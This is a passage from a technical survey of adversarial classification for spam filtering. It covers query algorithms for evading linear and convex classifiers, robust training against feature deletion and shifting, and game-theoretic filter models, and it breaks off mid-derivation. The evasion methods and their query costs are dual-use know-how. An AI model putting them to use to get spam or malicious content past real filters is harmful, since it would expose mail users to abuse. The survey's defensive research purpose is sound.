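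To see why this is good enough, suppose the algorithm has stopped at five changes when two would suffice, and that the score has to fall by g. At least one of the two better changes must lower the score by g/2 or more. Any four of the five must lower it by less than g in total, since otherwise the fifth would be unnecessary. If those four are split into two pairs, one pair must lower the score by less than g/2. Replacing that pair with the better change would still leave the message below the threshold, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The full proof also handles changes that appear in both solutions. The argument requires every change to have the same cost, because otherwise one new change might cost more than the two it replaces.

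### The test on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of this algorithm on naive Bayes and maximum entropy (logistic regression) filters trained on their 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could alter only some of the almost 290,000 features, because it was limited to one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. For each combination of filter and list, they ran the algorithm 1,000 times and compared the number of words it added or disguised with the minimum needed to evade the filter, which they could calculate from the weights.

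| Word list | Filter | Median changes | Median cost ÷ minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dictionary | naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| dictionary | maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| frequent | naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| frequent | maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| random | naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
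| random | maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst result in any setting used 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, within the guaranteed factor of 2. A shorter word list cut the median number of queries at least tenfold and added only a few changes to the message. Naive Bayes took more queries and more changes than maximum entropy, which Lowd and Meek attribute to naive Bayes's smaller weights. When few words change the score much, disguising a message takes many changes, and the algorithm has many to test.

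These figures leave out the runs that failed. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the algorithm never found its first sign witness. At that stage the spammer could swap only words in the body of the two starting emails, and other features, such as those from the subject line, sometimes decided the label regardless. Lowd and Meek expected that starting from a different pair of emails would usually work, but they did not test this. The algorithm failed more often on the maximum entropy filter, even though that filter was cheaper to evade in the successful runs.

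### Classifiers with a curved boundary

Many detectors are not linear. An anomaly detector might accept everything within a certain distance of normal network traffic, which makes its boundary a sphere. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose malicious or innocent region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear classifiers are a special case because both their regions are convex.

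Learning the whole boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many queries. Nelson and colleagues avoided this by searching directly for a low-cost evasion. Suppose the malicious region is convex and the attacker's cost is linear. The vectors that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal input. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. If all the corners are malicious, everything between them is malicious too, by convexity, so the minimum evasion cost is above C. If any corner is innocent, the attacker has found an evasion at cost C. Either result narrows the range, so the attacker can use binary search over C to find the minimum cost.

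The search takes at most 2D queries for each of L steps, where L depends on the starting range and the precision required. If the attacker knows the minimum to within a factor of 16 and wants to be within 10% of it, L is 5. With 1,000 features, the search then takes at most 10,000 queries, and no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000. A refined version needs on the order of L + √L·D queries, which is fewer than Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers needs when L is large.

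When only the innocent region is convex, the diamond may touch it somewhere other than a corner, so testing the corners is not enough. The attacker can instead sample the innocent region with a random walk and repeatedly cut away the parts whose evasion cost is too high. The number of queries is polynomial, about D⁵ ignoring logarithmic factors, but for 1,000 features that is about 10¹⁵, far too many to send to a real system.

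The way in which separate changes add up to a cost also matters. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a longer version of the work, considered costs of the form

(c₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ|ᵖ + … + c_D|x_D − x_Dᵃ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the linear cost. With equal weights, p = 2 gives straight-line distance, and as p goes to infinity only the largest change counts. The table lists the number of queries needed to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost.

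| Cost | Only the malicious region known to be convex | Only the innocent region known to be convex |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | polynomial | hard in general |
| p = 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
| p = 2 | exponential for any fixed ε | polynomial |
| other p above 1 | exponential for small ε | polynomial |

The exponential entries arise because the attacker has too many directions to search. For p = 2, the vectors of equal cost form a sphere, and each query that the classifier labels malicious rules out a low-cost evasion in only a small cap of that sphere. The boundary could still come close to the ideal input in a direction that no query has covered. With 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum cost can take more than 10³⁷ queries, and getting within a factor of 2 can take over a million.

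This bound gives a defender limited reassurance. It applies to the classifier in the family that is hardest to evade, and a linear one remains easy because the attacker can learn its weights. The bound also makes only evasions near the minimum cost hard to find. For p = 2, testing the corners of the diamond still gets within about a factor of √D of the minimum, so with 100 features, an attacker who accepts a little over ten times the minimum cost needs only polynomially many queries.

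All these results assume that the attacker can submit any feature vector and that the classifier stays fixed. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real attacker has to send an actual email or file, and that it is generally difficult to construct one with a chosen feature vector. Their queries also surround the input the attacker wants to get through, which makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer.

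### What secrecy is worth to a defender

In their companion study of word lists, Lowd and Meek used about 62,000 queries to cut the number of added words needed to get spam past a naive Bayes filter from 112 to 29, and about 69,000 to cut the number for a maximum entropy filter from 149 to 9. Some 4,300 queries were enough to bring the maximum entropy number down to 20. A spammer who cannot see the filter must therefore write longer messages or send test emails. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

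Making the filter's answers less informative does not reliably make the attacker's search harder. If the filter gives wrong answers at a fixed rate, the attacker can repeat each test and average the results. Concentrating the errors near the boundary may reveal that the boundary is close, and it also makes the filter misclassify more ordinary mail. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, found a similar conflict for classifiers that can decline to answer. Abstaining near the boundary is the best policy against an attacker who already knows the classifier but the worst against one who is still learning it, because every abstention reveals that the boundary is nearby.

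Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from its outputs, though the copy is imperfect if the defender switches between classifiers at random. The attacker can then plan its evasion on the copy, as later attacks on substitute models do. However, the proof guarantees only average agreement on ordinary inputs. A disguised message may be unlike ordinary mail, so an evasion planned on the copy could still fail against the original.

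Some learning methods force the attacker to make more queries. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution but not the training examples, and asked how many queries it needs to cause half the errors that a fully informed attacker could. The more the boundary varies with the training examples, the more queries the attacker needs. On a simple two-dimensional task, for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, the number grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set. They argue that linear classifiers may be far less secure, which fits the earlier results, since a linear boundary has only one weight per feature to discover.

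In Lowd and Meek's retraining trials, word lists found through queries reduced the amount of spam the original filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on disguised messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammer in this test kept using the old list instead of querying the retrained filter, so the result depends on the provider retraining faster than the spammer can query again.

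They also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries. It was still easier to evade than naive Bayes, and they expected an even stronger penalty to make it less accurate on ordinary mail. Unlike secrecy, smaller weights also hinder a spammer who has already learned the whole filter, because they increase the minimum number of words needed to evade it.

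## Minimising the worst-case loss over altered features (from 2006)

In 2006 Globerson and Roweis proposed that a classifier's builder specify an attack in advance and train the classifier against it. Their attacker can set up to K features of any input to zero. A penalty on large weights, by contrast, makes a filter harder to evade in general but isn't designed for a particular attack.

They also did away with the attacker's utility. In Dalvi and colleagues' game the spammer has earnings and costs, and the builder has to estimate both. Globerson and Roweis's game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The attacker pays nothing for a deletion and wants the classifier's loss to be as large as possible, so the builder only has to choose the attack set A(x). Training then means solving

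minimise over w: ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ [max over x′ in A(xᵢ) of loss(s(x′), yᵢ)]

Here w is the list of weights, ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, and C sets how much errors count relative to large weights. If the attacker can't change anything, this is the ordinary support vector machine.

Globerson and Roweis wanted to avoid guessing how features would disappear. A word such as "hurricane" can strongly indicate spam one month and be missing from the next month's mail, and camera pixels can fail. In a later chapter for *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), they and two co-authors grant that real spammers may not know the filter, which would make them weaker than the attacker in the model. The minimax guarantee also covers weaker attackers.

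### From K deletions to a quadratic program

Write aⱼ = 1 if the attacker deletes feature j and 0 if not. Deleting a feature removes its term wⱼxⱼ from the score, so the worst-case hinge loss on an input x with label y is

max over a of max(0, 1 − y·s(x) + Σ aⱼ·y·wⱼ·xⱼ), with Σ aⱼ = K

The quantity y·wⱼ·xⱼ is feature j's contribution to the margin, which is how far the score lies on the correct side of 0. The attacker does the most damage by deleting the K features with the largest contributions, and sorting the contributions is enough to find them.

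In the toy spam message, "free" contributes 2 and "offer" contributes 1.5. One deletion removes "free" and leaves a score of 1.5, so the filter still flags the message and the hinge loss is 0. Two deletions leave a score of 0, so the message gets through and the loss is 1. The attacker can also alter legitimate mail. Deleting "thesis" from the student's message raises its score from −0.5 to 2 and its loss from 0.5 to 3.

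Training is harder than attacking because the most damaging deletions change whenever the weights do. Globerson and Roweis handled this in two steps. First, they let the attacker delete fractions of features, with each aⱼ between 0 and 1 and the total still K. This doesn't help the attacker, because splitting one deletion between two features removes an average of their contributions, which is never more than the larger of the two.

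The attacker's problem is now a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose minimum equals the first one's maximum. Here the dual is

minimise K·z + Σ vⱼ
subject to vⱼ ≥ y·wⱼ·xⱼ − z and vⱼ ≥ 0

Here z acts as a threshold, and vⱼ is the amount by which feature j's contribution exceeds z, or zero if it doesn't. The sum of the K largest contributions is never more than Kz plus the sum of all the vⱼ, and the two are equal when z is chosen to minimise this bound. For one deletion from the toy message, z = 1.5 and an excess of 0.5 for "free" give a total of 2, which is the contribution of "free".

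The second step is to put the dual into the training problem. Since both are minimisations, they merge into one:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to, for every input i and feature j:
ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ) + K·zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, and ξᵢ ≥ 0
vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢ·wⱼ·xᵢⱼ − zᵢ, and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0

This is a convex quadratic program, so standard software can find the best weights in polynomial time. But the program is large, because every training input needs its own surcharge for every feature. With 100 images of 784 pixels there are 78,400 surcharges, while an ordinary support vector machine for the same data has fewer than 900 variables. Globerson and Roweis considered the method feasible for about a thousand inputs with a thousand features. The 2008 chapter describes a faster solver that works on the weights directly. In each round it finds the K worst deletions for every input and uses them to tighten a lower bound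 on the total loss. Its memory use and time per round grow in proportion to the amount of data.

### What the deletion experiments measured

Globerson and Roweis first tested the method on handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They chose 12 pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, that an ordinary support vector machine confused more than 5% of the time, and trained on only 50 images of each digit. As they deleted more pixels from each test image, up to 150, the error rate of their classifier rose more slowly than that of the support vector machine.

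They also tested on two collections of email, again with 50 training examples. Spambase has 57 features, and the other collection, 5,000 messages from one author's mailbox, has 185. On Spambase, their filter made fewer errors than the support vector machine even when they deleted no features. They suggested that the mail had changed over time or that the support vector machine had overfitted so small a sample. On the mailbox, their filter did better with up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both filters did no better than giving every message the more common label.

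These results do not measure worst-case performance, because Globerson and Roweis deleted the test features at random. Fifty random pixels out of 784 include, on average, only about three of the 50 that an attacker would choose. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 random deletions, training with K = 25 gave the best results. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using images with the same number of deletions as the test images, which a filter's builder could not do before an attack.

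If deletions are random, training for the average case works better. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) repeats the digit experiment with a method that minimises the expected loss over random deletions, and this method produced more robust classifiers than the worst-case method. *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) reports a similar advantage once more than 10% of the pixels are missing. These results provide little evidence about evasion, since neither comparison included an attacker who picks the pixels.

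The 2008 chapter has a more realistic test, with no artificial deletions. The filters were trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested on 7,500 from three others, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. The ordinary support vector machine classified 77.2% correctly, and the deletion-trained filter with K = 14 classified 86.6% correctly. Spreading the weight over more words evidently helped the filter classify other people's mail, but the difference between inboxes is not an attack on the filter.

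### Features that are harder to remove

Counting deletions treats every feature as equally easy to remove. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) introduced a model in which each feature has a value and the attacker can delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. Suppose "free" has a value of 3 and "offer" a value of 1. If N is 2, the attacker can remove only "offer", and the toy message keeps a score of 2. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) developed the model further.

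Their training problem has a constraint for every set J of features that could survive an attack. If V(J) is the total value of the survivors and P is the least value that can survive, the constraint is

y · (score from the features in J) ≥ V(J)/P − ξ

where ξ is the loss on that input. The classifier therefore has to be correct by a margin of at least 1 after the worst deletion, and by more when more features survive. The number of constraints is enormous. With 57 features of equal value and a budget of 5 deletions, each training example has over 4 million.

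Dekel and colleagues replaced these constraints with a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. As in the quadratic program, the attacker may delete fractions of features, but when features have unequal values this can help the attacker, who can use the last of the budget on part of a feature. Choosing what to delete is another form of the knapsack problem from Dalvi and colleagues' game. The best fractional attack splits at most one feature, so the relaxation adds at most one feature's contribution to the loss, and adds nothing if every value is 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number.

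Dekel and colleagues also replaced the usual sum-of-squares penalty with a cap on the size of every weight. The penalty lets a classifier put a large weight on one very informative feature if the other weights are small, whereas the cap pushes it to use many features. Methods that look for a short list of useful features do the opposite, which makes deletion attacks easier.

Unlike Globerson and Roweis, they proved a bound on the error rate for new inputs under attack. With high probability, this error rate is at most

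r + √(2rβ/(m − 1)) + 2β/(m − 1)

where m is the number of training examples and r is the share of them that some permitted deletion would bring below a chosen margin. The term β grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so the bound is informative only if there are many more examples than features. For a filter with as many features as Lowd and Meek's, all of equal value, it comes out above 100% even with their 490,000 training messages.

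Their experiments, unlike the earlier ones, used an attacker who knew the weights. The attacker ranked the features of each test input by contribution per unit of value and deleted them in that order until the budget ran out. In one artificial data set, two of the 22 features were copies of the correct label. When the attacker deleted both, the support vector machine's error rate was 47.7%, little better than guessing, and their method's was 22%, close to the best possible rate of about 20%. On Spambase, both their method and Globerson and Roweis's beat the support vector machine, with no clear difference between the two. On pairs of digits, where many pixels carry overlapping information, their method was clearly better than both.

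The digit result depends on the values they assigned to the pixels. When every pixel had a value of 1, an attacker with even a small budget could ruin every classifier they tried on MNIST, including their own. They therefore based each pixel's value on how much it reveals about the digit, so that deleting the most useful pixels uses up the most budget. They argue that an engineer could install more reliable sensors for those pixels, but email has no equivalent step. A spammer may need some of the words that indicate spam to make the sale, but can easily replace others, and how well a word indicates spam doesn't show whether it can be replaced.

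### Scaling and shifting features

Spammers do more than delete words, and Teo, Globerson and colleagues (2007) showed in *Convex Learning with Invariances* that the same approach works for any attack set in which a computer can find the most damaging change for a given classifier. For a fixed change, the hinge loss is a convex function of the weights, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, however irregular the attack set is.

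The algorithm starts with an empty list of altered examples. It finds the worst version of each training input for the current weights and adds it to the list if its loss is larger than that of the versions already listed. It then refits the classifier to the list and repeats. Later work on neural networks also trains on attacks computed against the current classifier, but without the guarantee that convexity provides.

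The builder still has to decide which changes leave the label unchanged. Teo and colleagues give the example of "Viagra", which a spammer might write as "V1agra". One substitution is harmless, but a substitution and an insertion can turn "Viagra" into "diagram". In their spam test, the attacker can multiply the counts of up to K words by any factor between l and u. Setting l = 0 and u = 1 gives deletion. They used the same three inboxes as the 2008 chapter, but with different preprocessing. The ordinary filter classified 74.8% of messages correctly, the deletion-trained filter 81.7%, and a filter trained against factors from 0.5 to 8 83.7%.

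However, multiplying a count of zero by eight still gives zero. Neither attack set lets a spammer add a word that the message lacks, so neither covers adding "meeting" and "thesis" in the running example.

In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) allowed features to increase as well as decrease, but only in malicious inputs. In their free-range model, the attacker can move every feature by up to a fraction f of the distance to its lowest or highest possible value. With f = 0.5, each word in the toy message can go halfway from present to absent or the reverse, and the score falls from 3.5 to −0.25. With f = 1, the attacker can replace the entire message.

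Their restrained model lets each feature move only towards a target t, such as the average innocent input, and by at most

c₁ · (1 − c₂ · |tⱼ − xⱼ| / (|tⱼ| + |xⱼ|)) · |tⱼ − xⱼ|

Both constants lie between 0 and 1. A larger c₁ makes the attack stronger, and a larger c₂ makes it weaker by restricting features that are far from their targets, on the reasoning that a malicious input becomes less useful as it comes to resemble an innocent one. For both models, training is again a quadratic program.

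In the tests, Zhou and colleagues moved every malicious input part of the way towards a randomly chosen innocent one. They deliberately used an attack that matched neither model. The table gives the percentage of inputs classified correctly on Spambase and on a collection of web pages. The free-range model used f = 0.5, and the restrained model used c₂ = 0.5 on Spambase and c₁ = 0.5 on the web pages, with the other constant set to 1.

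| Data | Training | No attack | 30% of the way | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | ordinary | 88.1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| Spambase | free-range | 87.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| Spambase | restrained | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 |
| web pages | ordinary | 87.4 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 |
| web pages | free-range | 68.4 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| web pages | restrained | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 |

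On Spambase, both kinds of training lowered accuracy by about one percentage point without an attack and raised it by about 12 when malicious inputs moved 70% of the way. On the web pages, where the classes lie closer together, the free-range model lost 19 points without an attack. With f = 0.7 its accuracy was 60.6% at every attack strength, presumably because it gave every page the same label. The restrained model did much better there, but with c₂ = 1 the limit in its formula is zero whenever a feature is zero, so the attacker can't add anything that a page doesn't already contain.

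### Distance to the boundary

The simplest attack set is a ball around x, containing every vector x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change δ. The three common norms are the equal-weight costs that Nelson and colleagues studied: L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 (straight-line distance) and L∞ (the largest single change).

For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss over such a ball has a short formula. Changing x to x + δ adds w·δ to the score, where w·δ is the sum of each change multiplied by its weight. The most that a change of size 1 can add is the dual norm of the weights:

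‖w‖* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

A change of size ε can add at most ε times as much. The ball is symmetric, so the attacker can lower the score by the same amount. The margin y·w·x therefore falls by exactly ε‖w‖* in the worst case, and

worst-case hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·w·x + ε‖w‖*)

The attacker reaches the boundary when ε‖w‖* equals the original margin, so the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm ‖w‖*. The toy message has a margin of 3.5.

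| Norm that limits the attack | Most damaging change | Dual norm of the toy weights | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | the whole budget on "thesis" | largest weight, 2.5 | 1.4 |
| L2 | each word in proportion to its weight | square root of the sum of squares, 3.84 | 0.91 |
| L∞ | the full amount on every word | sum of the weights' sizes, 7.5 | 0.47 |

The L1 distance is the 1.4 units of "thesis" that Lowd and Meek's attacker would add. Dekel and colleagues' cap on individual weights suits their purpose because, as the L1 row shows, an attacker whose total change is fixed puts all of it on the feature with the largest weight. A cap does little against an L∞ attack when there are many features, because small changes to thousands of them add up.

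This formula needs no extra variables, which is one reason the model is still used. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), for example, uses a support vector machine of this kind, with the smallest weights that give every training input a margin of at least 1 after the worst L∞ change.

### When an ordinary penalty is already a defence

The term ε‖w‖* looks very much like a penalty on large weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that under certain conditions it is exactly that. In their model the attacker has one budget T for the whole training set and divides it among the inputs as it likes, so that ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ T. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then for any weights

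largest total hinge loss = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ)) + T‖w‖*

A support vector machine with a penalty of T‖w‖* minimises the right-hand side. The standard version squares the norm, but this only changes the constant in front of it. Every ordinary support vector machine of this kind is therefore already a minimax classifier for some T.

The proof first shows that an attacker with a budget of T can't add more than T‖w‖* to the total hinge loss, because changing input i by an amount tᵢ raises its loss by at most tᵢ‖w‖*. It then shows that the attacker can achieve this maximum by using the whole budget on one input that is already on the wrong side of the boundary. That input's loss is positive and keeps rising as the attacker moves it further from the boundary. The condition on the data ensures that such an input always exists. Without one, the attacker might have to use part of the budget to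 bring an input within 1 of the boundary, where losses begin, and the formula would then give only an upper bound.

A shared budget allows a much weaker attack than a separate budget for each input. Suppose the training set contains 10,000 copies of the toy message and T = 100 in the L1 norm. The shared budget is enough to bring only 71 copies to the boundary, whereas a separate budget of 1.4 for each message would bring all 10,000 there. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets overly conservative, because this means assuming that every input suffers its worst change at the same time. That objection is fair for noise, which rarely pushes every input in the most harmful direction. But a spammer can disguise every message, so separate budgets are the better model of evasion.

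The theorem therefore doesn't show that an ordinary support vector machine resists evasion. A strong enough penalty does give some protection, however, because

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖*) ≤ Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ)) + mε‖w‖*

The left-hand side is the worst-case loss when each of m inputs has its own budget ε, and the right-hand side is the objective of an ordinary support vector machine with a penalty m times as large. This is consistent with Lowd and Meek's finding that a stronger penalty forced spammers to use more words. But the larger penalty also adds to the objective for inputs whose loss the attacker cannot raise. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, the attacker can lower the toy message's score by 1.5, to 2, where the hinge loss is still 0, but the ordinary penalty adds 1.5 for that message.

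Xu and colleagues also used their theorem to explain why penalties help even when there is no attacker. With enough data, almost every new input lies close to a training input with the same label. The new data is then a slightly altered copy of the training data, so a classifier that tolerates small alterations does about as well on both. For classifiers with curved boundaries, training against small attacks amounts instead to penalising a kind of length of the decision boundary, a result that *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on.

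### Attack sets that are too large or the wrong shape

Critics of worst-case training object that it prepares for attacks nobody would carry out. A spammer, for instance, wants sales rather than classification errors, so later models give the attacker its own costs. The objection also applies to the set of attacks considered, where the evidence is mixed. The free-range classifier on web pages was clearly too pessimistic, as was the equal-value model on MNIST. But on Spambase the same free-range model did almost no harm, and deletion training improved accuracy on unattacked mail from other inboxes. Worst-case training does harm when the attacker's budget is large compared with the gap between the classes.

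The 2008 chapter says its attacker may be too strong and recommends choosing K by testing on held-out data, with K = 0 as an option. This works for changes that already appear in the held-out data, such as differences between inboxes. But it can't identify the right K for an attack that hasn't started, and for a filter that currently faces no evasion, it may well select K = 0, which gives no protection.

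The model is also pessimistic because it lets the attacker choose separate deletions for every input. Globerson and Roweis also considered an attacker who must delete the same K features from every input, which is closer to a spammer who stops using certain words across a whole campaign. The training problem remains convex, but sorting no longer finds the worst deletions, because a feature that matters in one message may not matter in another. They knew of no efficient alternative to checking every set of K features, and with 57 features and K = 10 there are about 43 billion sets.

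Another objection is that balls fit yes-or-no features badly, and this is clearly true for the L∞ norm. A word is either present or absent, so the smallest change to a feature is 1. An L∞ ball with a radius below 1 therefore contains no altered message, and one with a radius of 1 contains every possible message. The toy message's L∞ distance of 0.47 doesn't correspond to any message a spammer could send. At a radius of 0.5, the formula gives a worst-case score of −0.25, although the attacker cannot alter the message within that radius.

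The L1 ball fits better, because a radius of K covers every way of adding or removing K words. But it also includes impossible changes. With a radius of 2, the worst case is adding "thesis" twice, which gives a score of −1.5. If each word can change only once, the worst case is adding "thesis" and removing "free", which gives a score of −1. Any guarantee for the ball also holds for the real messages inside it, so including impossible changes makes the training too cautious but not unsafe.

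A builder can avoid the mismatch by using the exact attack set, in which the spammer adds or removes up to K words. Each change lowers the score by a fixed amount, so the worst attack again consists of the K largest drops, and Globerson and Roweis's derivation still works with these drops in place of the margin contributions. Unlike their deletion model, this set includes the good-word attack. One change lowers the toy message's score to 1 and two lower it to −1, whereas two deletions lowered it to 0.

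## Games in which the attacker pursues its own costs (from 2009)

Brückner and Scheffer gave each player its own costs in their 2009 model because a spammer wants revenue, not classification errors. A filter designed to withstand edits that no spammer would find worthwhile may lose accuracy without any benefit.

Dalvi et al. (2004) gave the spammer earnings and costs but worked out only one reply for each side. Later researchers looked for an equilibrium. They made the search manageable by restricting the classifier's builder to choosing a list of weights and letting features take any value, so both players face smooth optimisation problems.

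### Two cost functions

The builder chooses the weights w. The other player, the sender, stands for everyone who sends mail, legitimate writers included, and turns each of the n training messages xᵢ into an altered version x′ᵢ. Their costs are

builder: Σ cᵢ · loss_B(s(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²
sender: Σ dᵢ · loss_S(s(x′ᵢ)) + (ρ/2n) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The factors cᵢ and dᵢ are the importance of message i to the builder and the sender, respectively, and each set sums to 1. As before, λ is the strength of the builder's penalty on large weights. The manipulation cost is the squared straight-line distance between the two feature vectors, so doubling a change quadruples the cost, and ρ is the strength of the sender's penalty for editing.

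The sender's loss depends only on the score, because spammers and students alike want their mail delivered. On legitimate mail the two players therefore want the same thing, which a zero-sum game cannot express. In the version that Brückner and Scheffer used most, both losses are logistic:

loss_B = ln(1 + e^(−y·s)), loss_S = ln(1 + e^s)

The sender's loss is close to zero at very low scores and rises almost linearly at high ones, so the sender gains little by editing a message that already scores well below the threshold.

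The editing cost alone makes the game non-zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer proved in 2009 that if the two losses are exact opposites and the game has a single Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium is the minimax solution for a joint cost equal to the builder's loss plus the penalty on weights minus the attacker's editing cost. The game then differs from worst-case training only in that the attacker is penalized for each change.

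### When both players move at once

In the 2009 game, neither player sees the other's choice. A builder who plays a Nash equilibrium relies on the sender to play the same one. If there are two equilibria and the players pick different ones, both can end up with arbitrarily high costs, so it matters whether the equilibrium is unique.

In their 2012 paper, Brückner and colleagues proved that the game has at least one equilibrium if both losses are convex and smooth, both penalties are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a convex, closed and bounded set. It has exactly one if three further conditions hold:

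- Both losses have the same curvature, meaning the same second derivative, at every score.
- The product λρ is large enough. For the penalties above, it must exceed n·t²·Σcᵢdᵢ, where t is half the largest absolute value that the sum of the two losses' slopes can take.
- Either the players assign the same importance to each message, or the cost of altering one message does not depend on the changes to the others. Squared distance meets this condition.

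With logistic losses and equally important messages, the second condition holds whenever λρ is at least 1. If editing is easy, with ρ = 0.5, the builder needs a λ of at least 2. If ρ = 4, a λ of 0.25 is enough. The builder should put less trust in large weights learned from the training mail when future mail may differ more from that mail.

The curvature condition is the more restrictive one. Logistic losses meet it because the two players' losses are either identical or mirror images of each other, but losses estimated separately from a provider's accounts and a spammer's would almost certainly violate it. Even under this condition, the two players can give the same message different weights.

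The 2012 theorem replaced one from 2009 that had weaker conditions. Besides convexity and smoothness, the 2009 theorem required only that one player's loss rise with the score while the other's fell. Christian Kanzow, who became a co-author of the 2012 paper, found a mistake in its proof. The proof used a matrix that describes how each player's incentives shift when either player's choice changes. It wrote this matrix as the sum of two others, showed that all the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum. This inference can fail when the matrices are not symmetric. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has the eigenvalues 12 and −8.

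To test how much the bound on λρ matters in practice, Brückner and colleagues ran two algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. Every run reached the same equilibrium when the bound held, and even when λρ was only a quarter of the required minimum. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or approached different equilibria. The bound is therefore somewhat stricter than necessary, but some such condition seems to be needed.

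Choosing ρ is harder. The researchers tried to estimate it by training on the 2,000 oldest emails and testing on the next 2,000, but its value barely affected the results on that mail, although it mattered a great deal on later mail. They concluded that ρ is difficult to estimate without labelled future mail or some other knowledge of the senders. The model therefore replaces the attack budget of worst-case training with a penalty, ρ, that is no easier to measure.

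They also tested the filters against a computed attack, in which the sender altered a separate sample of 400 emails according to the equilibrium strategy. The table gives the F-measure for ordinary logistic regression and for the Nash version. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of spam that the filter catches).

| Email collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Nash, attacked |
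|---|---|---|---|---|
| email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter lost 0.033 without an attack and gained 0.013 with one, so it would be the better choice only if attacks occurred more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing lists, the threshold would be 15%. Both filters were tested on the same altered mail, which the sender had prepared for the Nash filter. An attacker who knew either filter's weights could have targeted that filter instead, and the test does not measure how well either would have performed against such an attack.

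The computed attacks look more like spammers' behaviour than pure deletion does. On the provider's mail, the sender in the logistic game added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and removed 31.2, but changed fewer than two words in each legitimate message. The model allows changes to legitimate mail, but legitimate senders mostly have no reason to make them because their messages already get through.

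### When the builder commits first

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) modeled spammers who can test messages before the real mailing. The classifier's builder is the leader in their game and looks for the weights that will have the lowest cost after the sender's best reply. If several replies are equally good for the sender, the builder assumes the one most harmful to the builder.

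This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. Such problems are NP-hard in general, even when every function in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer found a case in which the inner problem nearly disappears. Once the weights are fixed, the sender can treat each message separately and minimise

d · loss_S(w·x′) + (ρ/2n)‖x′ − x‖²

Only movement along the weight vector w changes the score. Movement in any other direction costs something and gains nothing, so the best reply has the form x′ = x + τw for some number τ. This raises the score by τ‖w‖², and setting the derivative to zero gives

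τ = −(n/ρ) · d · loss_S′(s(x) + τ‖w‖²)

where loss_S′ is the slope of the sender's loss. The builder can now solve a single problem:

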